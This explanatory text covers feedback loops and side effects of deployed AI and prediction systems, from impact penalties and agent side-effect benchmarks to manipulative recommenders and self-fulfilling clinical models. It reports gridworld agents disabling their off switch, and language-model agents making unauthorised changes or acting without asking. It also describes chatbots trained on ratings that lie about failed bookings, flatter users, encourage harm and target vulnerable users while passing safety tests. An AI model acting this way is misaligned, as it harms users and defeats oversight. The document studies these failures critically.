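Nokhiz and colleagues apply their approach to an office water cooler. A company wants its staff to waste less time waiting there, so it assigns everyone a time slot. But people also talk at the cooler, and the schedule breaks up their conversations. The employees count as outsiders because the company left their goals out of its calculation and gave them no say in it. The proposed correction adds a term for every pair of employees. The company incurs a penalty C if the schedule separates the two and gains a benefit B if it puts them in the same slot.

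For example, take four employees and two slots, and suppose each person waits one minute for every other person in their slot. If two people use each slot, the total wait is 4 minutes. If all four use one slot, it is 12. Under the original objective, the even split is therefore better, but it keeps only 2 pairs together and separates 4, while a single slot keeps all 6 together. With B and C measured in minutes, the single slot becomes better once B + C exceeds 2.

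The correction can therefore reverse the decision, as intended. But B and C may be the same thing, because what two people lose by missing a conversation is presumably the benefit they would have had from it. If that benefit is worth 1.5 minutes, counting it twice changes the decision from keeping the separate slots to abolishing them.

It also matters whose benefit B includes. Nokhiz and colleagues describe it as a benefit to the company, such as new ideas, and look for the conversations that improve productivity. An employee's enjoyment of talking to a friend is not counted. They also mention that fewer chats might give staff more privacy, but the final objective has no term for that. The company gets a better estimate of its own interests, but much of the externality is still left out.

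Choosing the weights is similarly difficult. Nokhiz and colleagues ask how to compare an hour's delay in building a road with a household having to move, and they don't claim to settle such conflicts. They would adjust the weights over time as harms appear and stakeholders respond. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) describes a planning system with penalties for breaking policies. The paper assumes that experts in the field and ethics specialists set the penalties together, for example on a scale from 1 to 3. In either case, the organisation that runs the system will often decide whom to consult, and it saves money if the weights or penalties for harm are low.

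Even a penalty of the right size has no effect if the system learns only from old records, as happened with the lender's penalty for missed payments. For the penalty to work, the designer has to look for the performatively optimal model.

### Penalising side effects that nobody listed

Nobody can price a harm that nobody has thought of. Some researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty on disturbing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain the aim with two examples. A robot that crosses a room should go around a vase in its way, even if the detour takes a little longer. A robot that makes an omelette should still break the eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase but also rule out the omelette, so Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

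task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

Going straight through the vase saves only a moment, so a moderate β is enough to prevent it. The reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs. The designer has to decide how to measure deviation and what baseline to measure it from.

One simple measure is how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline. But a single irreversible act already brings the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* instead measures how much the agent has reduced its access to all possible states, where a state is a complete description of the situation:

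deviation = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

R(x; s) is 1 if the agent is already in state s, 0 if it can't reach s from x, and between 0 and 1 if reaching s takes time. If we ignore travel time, an agent that could have reached ten states from the baseline and can now reach only seven of them has a deviation of 0.3.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extend this from reaching states to pursuing goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them:

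R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could then collect if it pursued extra goal i, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose a factory robot has two extra goals and could collect 10 on each after doing nothing. If it breaks a machine, it could collect only 4 on one goal but still 10 on the other. The changes add up to 6 and the scale is 20, so with Turner and colleagues' default λ of 0.67, the penalty reduces the robot's reward by 0.67 × 6/20, or about 0.2.

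The extra goals don't have to resemble what the designer wants. A broken machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer should have specified. Turner and colleagues drew the extra goals at random and tested the method in *gridworlds*, simple games in which an agent moves between squares. As few as five extra goals were enough to discourage side effects. With λ above 1, however, the agent was so cautious that it never finished its task, because finishing ended the game and with it every chance to pursue the extra goals.

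#### What the agent should compare itself with

Each of the usual baselines leads to a characteristic failure.

| Baseline | Comparison | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | It prevents changes that other people make |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | It completes its task and then undoes the result |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | It can miss effects that take time to appear |

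Krakovna and colleagues built gridworlds to test for these failures and scored agents from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the best behaviour. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats it, the starting state can no longer be reached, so agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty and a starting-state baseline took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

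In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off the end of a conveyor belt. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so the inaction baseline counts an intact vase as a deviation. With several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. It again scored 0, compared with 0.98 without a penalty. In both cases, badly designed penalties were worse than none. The penalties did help when the agent had to push a box out of its way. Without a penalty, the agent pushed the box into a corner from which it could not be retrieved, whereas with either relative reachability or attainable utility it took a slightly longer and safer route.

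Stepwise inaction avoided the problems with the sushi and the vase, but it can miss delayed effects. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down in two steps unless it disables its off switch. If the only extra goal is to stay on, comparing outcomes one step ahead gives a penalty of just 1 for disabling the switch, because the agent could still disable it at the next step if it did nothing now. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250 at their default settings. The basic version of their method failed this test. The agent can avoid the mistake by simulating several steps ahead, but this requires an accurate model of what will happen.

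The off switch also explains why attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that prevents its own shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with an inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch if the penalty covered only losses but left it alone if the penalty covered gains too. However, penalising gains also gives the agent less reason to make useful improvements.

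Doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline either. A driverless car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, and spilling a passenger's coffee looks harmless by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that a better default, such as following the road, is hard to define for every task. For a bank, it's unclear whether "doing nothing" means refusing a loan, offering the standard rate or keeping last year's model.

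The penalties also depend on the system boundary. If the bank's description of the world leaves out the landlord, nothing that happens to the landlord can increase the penalty. A fuller description would require much more computation. The exact version of relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which is already impractical outside gridworlds.

### Side effects of language-model agents

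Agents built on language models can now edit files, change permissions and send emails, so researchers can study side effects in ordinary software. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to such agents. It replaces the extra goals with scores from other evaluators and adjusts λ automatically to keep violations near a chosen rate.

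Recent benchmarks measure side effects directly. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei et al., 2026) gives coding agents harmless requests and uses one program to check whether they finished the task and another to check for a particular kind of damage. In one task, a user wants a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. An agent can achieve this by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to change.

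Four agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95.1 percent of the tasks on average, but only 37 percent without causing the damage being tested for. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks without that damage, at 44.7 percent.

These figures don't measure how often coding agents cause damage in everyday use, because the cases were selected for damage. Chen and colleagues started with ordinary tasks and had language models alter the wording until a weaker agent completed the task while also doing damage. They collected 1,046 such cases and kept the 150 that other models rated highest for quality. When people reviewed 25 of these, they judged 84 percent to be valid examples. The stronger agents, none of which were used to build the benchmark, also caused damage in many of the same cases, and task completion did not reveal it.

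*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports less extreme results. It covers 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes the user has authorised. Eleven models attempted every task once, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the goal.

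Much of the problem came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward an email when two emails matched the description. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking 38.8 percent of the time. On tasks with a clear request, only 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorised change. Models with similar success rates also differed greatly in how often they made unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each achieved the goal in about 88 percent of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9 percent and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 percent.

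A list of authorised changes is a hard constraint written for one task. Anything outside the list counts as a violation, so there is no need to choose a baseline, but somebody has to write the list, and reasonable people can disagree about it. Counting only changes visible outside the organisation lowers the violation rate from 15.2 to 7.6 percent. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) uses a broader standard, under which a judge marks down any agent that puts a performance target ahead of the ethical or safety constraints in its instructions.

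Enforcing the constraint can also keep models from finishing tasks. On a subset of 115 tasks, *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested a rule that required confirmation. The rule cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent in three models, but it also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. An office that adopted such a rule would have to decide how much unfinished work it would accept in exchange for fewer unwanted changes.

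### When changing people raises the score

The most serious objection is that even a system whose objective includes people's wishes can raise its score by changing those wishes instead of satisfying them. Großmann calls this *performative target shift*, because the system changes the preferences people will later use to judge it.

Suppose a news app can show a reader either general news or outrage. The reader prefers general news at first, but starts to like outrage after a week of it.

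| Articles | Clicks in week 1 | Clicks in week 2 | Total | Total if the reader's taste stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General news | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Outrage | 8 | 15 | 23 | 16 |

A recommender that maximises this week's clicks recommends general news, but one that maximises clicks over two weeks and can predict how its recommendations change the reader's taste recommends outrage content. Better modelling of feedback loops makes the problem worse here, because a system can't exploit its influence on the reader until it has modelled that influence.

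Designing a recommender to look only one week ahead may not stop it from learning to change its users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave learning programs a game in which one action always earned more immediate reward but lowered the next round's reward. A program that maximises only immediate reward should always take that action. But when an outer tuning process repeatedly copied the settings and learned behaviour of the most successful programs, the programs could learn to give up immediate reward for a better position later. The researchers also found that, in a simulated recommender, strong tuning of this kind improved performance by changing the users. A company could tune its news app this way by accident if it trained each version on one week's clicks and kept whichever version did best over a year.

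Krueger and colleagues addressed this by repeatedly moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence. Programs that had failed the test then passed it. A news company could rotate its recommenders among groups of readers in the same way, although this would not help if all the recommenders pushed readers in the same direction.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to measure and limit how recommenders change users' preferences. They simulated users whose preferences changed with what they saw, and trained a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change those preferences. Recommenders that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement shifted the simulated users' preferences in manipulative ways. The researchers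 then penalised shifts that went too far from a set they considered safe, such as the changes that would have happened without a recommender pursuing engagement. Recommenders trained with this penalty avoided the manipulation and still kept users engaged. Someone still has to define which shifts are safe, so the baseline problem applies to preferences too.

#### Language models trained on approval

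Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a similar incentive in chatbots. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and trained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The conversations started from about 128,000 different openings in four kinds of setting:

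- Some users wanted support for harmful desires such as drug use or theft. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Some asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed and they could not see this. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had worked or to talk them out of the trip.
- Some were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
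- Some asked about politics. The chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever they believed, however extreme.

In these experiments, every simulated user could be swayed into rewarding bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the setting about harmful desires so that only 2 percent of users were vulnerable. These users' background descriptions suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same as before training on standard tests for toxic language and *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

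To fix the problem, the researchers replaced up to 75 percent of the training data with material from safety datasets. The harmful behaviour fell only a little, but scores on the safety tests improved, so a developer who relied on those tests could have missed the problem. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but discouraged users from making them instead.

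Williams and colleagues simulated all the users and built into them the tendency to reward harmful behaviour, so the experiments show what training can do if such users exist but don't measure how many real people behave this way. They also give little support to the worry about long horizons. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and when the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not increase much. The chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had, which requires no long-term planning.

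A deployed chatbot soon showed a milder form of the same problem. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy under control. In an earlier statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed itself for focusing on short-term feedback and not considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

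This is the company's own diagnosis, not the result of a controlled test, but it fits the experiments. A short planning horizon removes one incentive for a system to change what people want. The system is still rewarded for exploiting what they already want, though, and it does not account for harm that appears later. Lengthening the horizon to include that harm brings back the incentive to change what people want, as in the news example.

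#### Excluding a causal path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed a way out of this dilemma in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The designer draws a diagram of how an action affects the reward, marks the parts that the agent should not try to control, and removes the effects that pass through them from the objective. The news app could still plan two weeks ahead, but it would calculate the second week's clicks as if its choices had not changed the reader's taste. Outrage would then score 16 instead of 23, so the app would choose general news, which scores 20.

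The method removes the app's incentive to change the reader's taste, but the taste can still change as a side effect. If outrage earned 11 clicks in the first week instead of 8, it would score 22 with the taste held fixed. The app would choose outrage for its immediate appeal, and the reader would still acquire a taste for it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the method for things that are unlikely to suffer much unless somebody tries to influence them.

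The designer also needs to know which paths exist and to estimate what would have happened without the excluded path. For a reader's opinions, that means predicting how they would have developed if the reader had been shown different news. Williams and colleagues discuss both path-specific objectives and Carroll's penalties, and doubt that any current proposal is sufficient without unrealistic assumptions.

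Some systems are also meant to influence people. A tutoring program should change what students know, and a health app may exist to help people stop smoking. Excluding such a path can rule out ways to help people, as the lender's example shows. Retraining on old records already treats missed payments as fixed, much as a path-specific objective would, so the lender misses the chance to set terms that its borrowers would find easier to meet.

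## Why accuracy after deployment can hide harm to patients

Hospitals use outcome prediction models to estimate things like a patient's chance of surviving six months, and doctors use the estimates to decide whom to treat. Developers usually justify such a model by showing that it predicts accurately. But in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that deploying a model can harm a group of patients while its measured accuracy stays the same or rises.

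In the main hypothetical example, a hospital has always given radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients with the longest expected survival. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they get low scores and no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

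Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. With radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months. Without it, 60 of the slow group still survive, but only 20 of the fast group do.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow tumours | Survivors, fast tumours | Overall survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 50% | 0.60 |
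| Slow tumours only | 60 | 20 | 40% | 0.71 |
| Fast tumours only | 60 | 40 | 50% | 0.60 |

*AUC* is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When a model gives only two scores, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the high score and the share of patients who died who had the low score. At first, 60 of the 100 survivors had slow tumours and 60 of the 100 patients who died had fast ones, so the AUC was 0.60. Under the new policy, 60 of the 80 survivors had slow tumours and 80 of the 120 patients who died had fast ones, so the AUC was 0.71.

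Twenty more people die, and their deaths improve the AUC because the model had already ranked them low. Treating only the fast group would have halved the number of treatments with no additional deaths, but the AUC would have stayed at 0.60. A hospital that chose between the two policies by AUC would therefore choose the one that leads to 20 more deaths.

### When a higher AUC means harm

The theorem assumes that before deployment either everyone got the treatment or nobody did. It also assumes that after deployment treatment depends on one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment therefore changes, so any change in AUC must come from that group. The AUC rises when the gap between the groups widens, either because the patients with the better outlook do better or because the others do worse.

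| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |

A falling AUC can therefore mean that a model is helping patients. Suppose that without a preventive drug, 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks. If doctors give the drug to the high-risk group and only 20 of those patients have heart attacks, the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.60. Someone who looked only at the AUC might withdraw a model that had prevented ten heart attacks.

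If a treatment never hurts anyone and doctors give it only to patients with a good outlook, the model's AUC cannot fall after deployment. This is true whether doctors using the model start treating people who had gone without the treatment or stop treating people who needed it, and no matter how accurate the model was on the old records.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also calculated what would happen under many combinations of risks and treatment effects. Some policies were harmful even though the AUC stayed stable or rose, including when treatment effects were not extreme and not very different between groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. These calculations used no patient data, so they don't show how often this happens in hospitals.

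Few hospitals fit the assumptions exactly. Doctors usually treat some patients and not others before any model arrives, and most models use many features. The warning still holds, because one counterexample is enough to show that a good AUC doesn't prove a model safe. The table is less reliable when the assumptions fail. If four-fifths of the cancer patients had slow tumours, for instance, the AUC would be 0.56 instead of 0.60 with no change in anyone's care. With more than two groups, harm to one could also come with gains for another, whereas in the simple setting harm to one group always lowers the average. The researchers recommend using the table only to review models that hospitals deployed without a proper evaluation.

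### What calibration can and cannot reveal

A model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, 40 of every 100 patients given a 40 percent chance of survival should survive. The radiotherapy model was calibrated on the old records. After deployment it still predicts 40 percent for patients with fast tumours, but only 20 percent survive. A calibration check would have caught this change, which looked like an improvement when measured by AUC.

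A successful model also fails this check. The high-risk heart patients had a predicted risk of 30 percent and an actual rate of 20 percent, which looks like an overestimate. The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model, but retraining the cancer model would make the harm permanent. The new model would predict 60 percent for slow tumours and 20 percent for fast ones. The hospital would keep treating only the slow group, so the predictions would keep coming true, which makes the model "stable" in the terminology of performative prediction.

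Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nobody's chance of the outcome, because the same predictions can match the old and the new survival rates only if those rates are equal. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only where the change makes no difference to the outcome.

Such a model can still be useful for treatment decisions, although they conclude that it is useless. Treating only the fast tumours would spare 100 people the side effects of radiotherapy while leaving every survival rate unchanged and the model calibrated. The theorem also relies on the single yes-or-no feature. In a richer model, patients with the same score could respond differently, and a new treatment might help half of them and hurt the other half equally, leaving the average and the calibration unchanged.

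*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) shows that decisions based on a calibrated model do no harm on average compared with treating everyone or nobody, though they can harm subgroups. This is consistent with the radiotherapy example because the two results define harm differently. The paper uses *net benefit*, a score that adds points for flagging patients who have the outcome and subtracts points for flagging those who don't. Every correct flag has the same value, so the score doesn't reflect that radiotherapy works for one group and does nothing for the other.

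*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) proposes another option, which is to compare predictions with what would have happened without treatment. A model that prevented heart attacks would then no longer appear to overestimate risk. But nobody can observe how a treated patient would have fared untreated, and the patients who do go untreated are a skewed sample. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) point out that these patients mostly have low predicted risk, and that a monitoring system that ignores this can raise too many false alarms. The researchers also used simulations to study how too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has deteriorated. One likely reason is that few high-risk patients go untreated if doctors act on every warning.

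### Deaths that seem to confirm the forecast

The problem is starker in intensive care. ECMO is life support in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. It uses a lot of staff and equipment and often causes complications, so a hospital might reasonably refuse it to patients with less than a 10 percent chance of survival. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a model trained on records from 2015 to 2020. It predicts a 9 percent chance of survival for a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as the model predicted. The same happens to similar patients over the next five years, and a retrained model then predicts that their chance of survival is 0 percent.

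If ECMO improved during those years, the hospital would never find out, because it no longer used ECMO on these patients. The hospital has complete records for them, ending in death, whereas a bank can at least see that repayment records are missing for the applicants it rejected.

The example is invented, but doctors have long faced the same problem with their own forecasts. When a patient remains in a coma after a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, and the death then looks like evidence that they were right. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,391 such patients at one American centre. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest, so nobody could observe whether full treatment would have led to recovery.

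The researchers asked 38 experts to review these cases in small groups and estimate each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. At least one expert put the chance at 1 percent or more in 913 cases (64 percent), but all the experts on a case did so in only 227. At least one put it at 10 percent or more in 203 cases, and all did in 18. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have lowered their estimates. Most of these patients probably would not have recovered, but a data set that treats every death as proof that the patient could not have recovered will make their condition look more hopeless than it is.

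*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used expert estimates of this kind to test prediction models on 2,497 cardiac-arrest patients. Models with similar AUCs on patients whose outcome was known could give very different probabilities to the 1,429 whose outcome was unknown. The usual test leaves out these patients, who are more than half the total and include many for whom a forecast could decide whether treatment continues. When the researchers adjusted their own model to agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate on the known cases. The experts may be wrong, so these results don't show which model is best.

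### Predicting the outcome of each treatment

Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) explain in *From algorithms to action* that an ordinary model estimates what will happen if doctors keep treating patients as they always have. They recommend *prediction under intervention*, which gives a separate prediction for each treatment the doctor is considering. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would predict 60 percent survival for a patient with a slow tumour, with or without treatment. For a patient with a fast tumour, it would predict 40 percent with treatment and 20 percent without, so the hospital would know whom to treat.

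Adding treatment to an ordinary model as one more input doesn't enable it to predict a patient's risk without that treatment. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using a model based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. The model gave a woman who smoked and took blood-pressure medication an 11 percent risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing only the medication input to "no" lowered her predicted risk to 8 percent. This doesn't mean she should stop taking the medication, because people who take it have probably had high blood pressure in the past, which raises their risk and which the model did not include.

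Leaving some patients out of the data causes similar problems. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that built ECMO prediction models. All 58 used data only from patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of eleven was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

Ignoring treatment altogether is no safer. In the 1990s, researchers used an algorithm to identify pneumonia patients with a low risk of death, so that doctors could treat them at home. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because the intensive hospital care they had often received had lowered their risk. Sending them home would have taken away that care.

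A hospital that has always given everyone radiotherapy needs data from untreated patients, ideally from a randomised trial, to predict survival without it. *From algorithms to action* describes how such a trial can also test a policy before anyone adopts it. Suppose a trial gave radiotherapy to a random half of each group. To evaluate the policy of treating only slow tumours, the hospital would look at the trial patients whose treatment happened to match it. Of these, 60 percent of the treated patients with slow tumours and 20 percent of the untreated patients with fast tumours survived, so the policy would give 40 percent survival overall. The same calculation gives 50 percent for treating only fast tumours. Both estimates assume that doctors would follow the policy exactly.

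Trials are often too small to support predictions based on many patient characteristics. Records from ordinary care cover more patients, but researchers who use them have to assume that they have measured everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

Repeat visits can also lead a model to count part of a drug's benefit twice. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls from 140 to 130 after they start medication. A model that uses the lower reading and also subtracts the drug's full benefit makes this mistake. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by keeping the pre-treatment reading of 140 in the model. In records of 4 million people in the UK, this removed the inconsistency between visits without making the model worse at ranking patients by risk. The method assumes that blood pressure would have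 stayed at 140 without the drug, which becomes less plausible as the years pass.

Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, reject the claim that models without causal information are futile at best and harmful at worst. They argue that if a treatment is known to work on average, it makes sense to offer it to people at high risk under current care. Their example is a tool that estimates the risk of violent offending among people with severe mental illness, which clinicians can use to decide who should get more frequent visits or help with substance misuse. They also note that prediction under intervention depends on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

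Their argument is convincing when patients with high scores get extra help and that help works for them. It is much less reassuring when a poor prognosis leads doctors to withhold treatments such as radiotherapy or ECMO, because a high risk of death doesn't show that treatment would fail.

### Judging the deployment by its results

The most direct test is a *cluster-randomised trial*, which gives the model to randomly chosen hospitals or teams of doctors and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the rest. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would show 40 percent survival with the model and 50 percent without it, regardless of how the AUC changed. Comparing survival before and after deployment gives weaker evidence, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

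If such a trial is cheap, *From algorithms to action* says it is reasonable to build an ordinary prediction model and use the trial to decide whether to adopt it. If a trial would be costly or unethical, the paper says prediction under intervention is preferable, because the effects of using such a model are easier to foresee. The results of even a successful trial go out of date. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that trials can take years, during which patients and treatments change, and the model may need retraining and another test.

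In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) look for ways to estimate these effects from records. They define the *deployment effect* as the average outcome with the system minus the average outcome without it. The *retraining effect* is the same comparison between a new model and the one it replaces. In their simulated example, about half of people have a bad outcome without the system, and about 1 in 33 do with it. Naive retraining then makes bad outcomes more common again, as it could with the readmission model that flagged patients for follow-up care.

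Boeken and colleagues show that estimating the effect from records of only one of these situations requires further assumptions. One solution is to record what staff do in response to the system. If a sepsis alarm helps patients only by prompting doctors to give fluids, a hospital can estimate the alarm's effect by combining data on how often the alarm changes that decision with data on how patients fare with and without fluids. The estimate will be wrong if the alarm also changes something that nobody records, such as how often nurses check on the patient.

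Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed guidance from the American and European drug regulators and found that the monitoring it recommends after deployment focuses on predictive performance. A hospital could follow that guidance, see the AUC of its radiotherapy model rise from 0.60 to 0.71, and report that the model was working better than before.

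## Maps and stock-and-flow models of whole systems

In the radiotherapy example, one decision leads directly to one outcome. In most organisations, though, a decision passes through queues, budgets and staff rotas before its full effect appears, and by then it may have changed the next decision. *System dynamics* is a method for mapping such chains of cause and effect and simulating them on a computer. The engineer Jay Forrester developed it in the 1950s to explain why inventories and orders in supply chains kept swinging. According to *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020), Forrester found that managers were causing the swings themselves because they ignored how their own decisions fed back. Donella Meadows later brought the method to general readers, and John Sterman wrote a standard textbook on it.

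### Building a model of a benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to flag claims that look overpaid. It flags 1,000 claims a week and demands money back unless a staff member checks the flag and cancels it. Forty percent of the people it flags appeal, and staff can hear 300 appeals a week. The numbers are invented, but Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair both involved wrongful demands on a large scale.

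The modeller first chooses the system boundary. Practitioners advise starting from a problem rather than the whole organisation, so the modeller sketches a graph, called the *reference mode*, of what has been going wrong over time and what people hope or fear will happen next. Here it would show the number of people waiting for a hearing. Flags, appeals and staff all affect that number, so they belong in the model. A claimant's unpaid rent probably doesn't, so it stays out unless someone insists on including it.

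Next the modeller draws a *causal loop diagram*, in which arrows connect causes to effects and each arrow has a sign. A plus means the two quantities move in the same direction if nothing else changes, and a minus means they move in opposite directions. The arrow from appeals to the backlog has a plus, since more appeals mean a larger backlog and fewer appeals mean a smaller one. The arrow from hearings to the backlog has a minus.

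The modeller then looks for paths that lead back to where they started. Suppose the agency has 50 staff, of whom 30 hear appeals and 20 check flags, and managers respond to a growing backlog by moving checkers to hearings. This creates two loops:

- A larger backlog puts more staff on hearings, who hear more appeals and reduce the backlog. This loop has one minus. An odd number of minuses makes a loop balancing.
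- A larger backlog leaves fewer checkers, who cancel fewer mistaken flags, so more people appeal and the backlog grows. This loop has two minuses, and an even number makes it reinforcing.

The diagram doesn't show which loop is stronger. To find out, the modeller turns it into a *stock-and-flow model*. The backlog is a stock because it accumulates, while appeals and hearings are the flows that fill and drain it:

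backlog(t) = backlog(0) + ∫₀ᵗ (appeals − hearings) ds

With 400 appeals and 300 hearings a week, the backlog grows by 100 a week and reaches 2,000 after 20 weeks. Someone who appeals at that point waits nearly seven weeks for a hearing. The model treats everyone in the backlog alike, whereas an agent-based simulation represents each person separately.

Now suppose managers move ten checkers to hearings in week 20. Each of them could check 50 flags a week and can now hear 10 appeals instead. When nobody checks the flags, 80 percent of the people flagged appeal, and they take eight weeks to file.

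| Week | Backlog if nobody moves | Wait (weeks) | Backlog if ten checkers move | Wait (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 6.7 | 2,000 | 5 |
| 28 | 2,800 | 9.3 | 2,000 | 5 |
| 36 | 3,600 | 12 | 3,600 | 9 |
| 72 | 7,200 | 24 | 10,800 | 27 |

For eight weeks the move seems to work, because staff hear as many appeals as arrive, 400 a week. Then the unchecked flags begin to produce appeals, which raises the total to 600 a week, and the backlog grows twice as fast as it did before the move. If managers respond by moving the other ten checkers, the agency will eventually receive 800 appeals a week and hear 500. The software flags 1,000 claims a week throughout, so an agency that judged it by flags per week would see no change.

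The modeller also has to *calibrate* the model, which means finding realistic numbers to put in it. Some of these come from records, and staff or claimants may have to estimate the rest. Martin and colleagues warn against leaving out a factor because nobody has data on it, since that amounts to assuming it has no effect.

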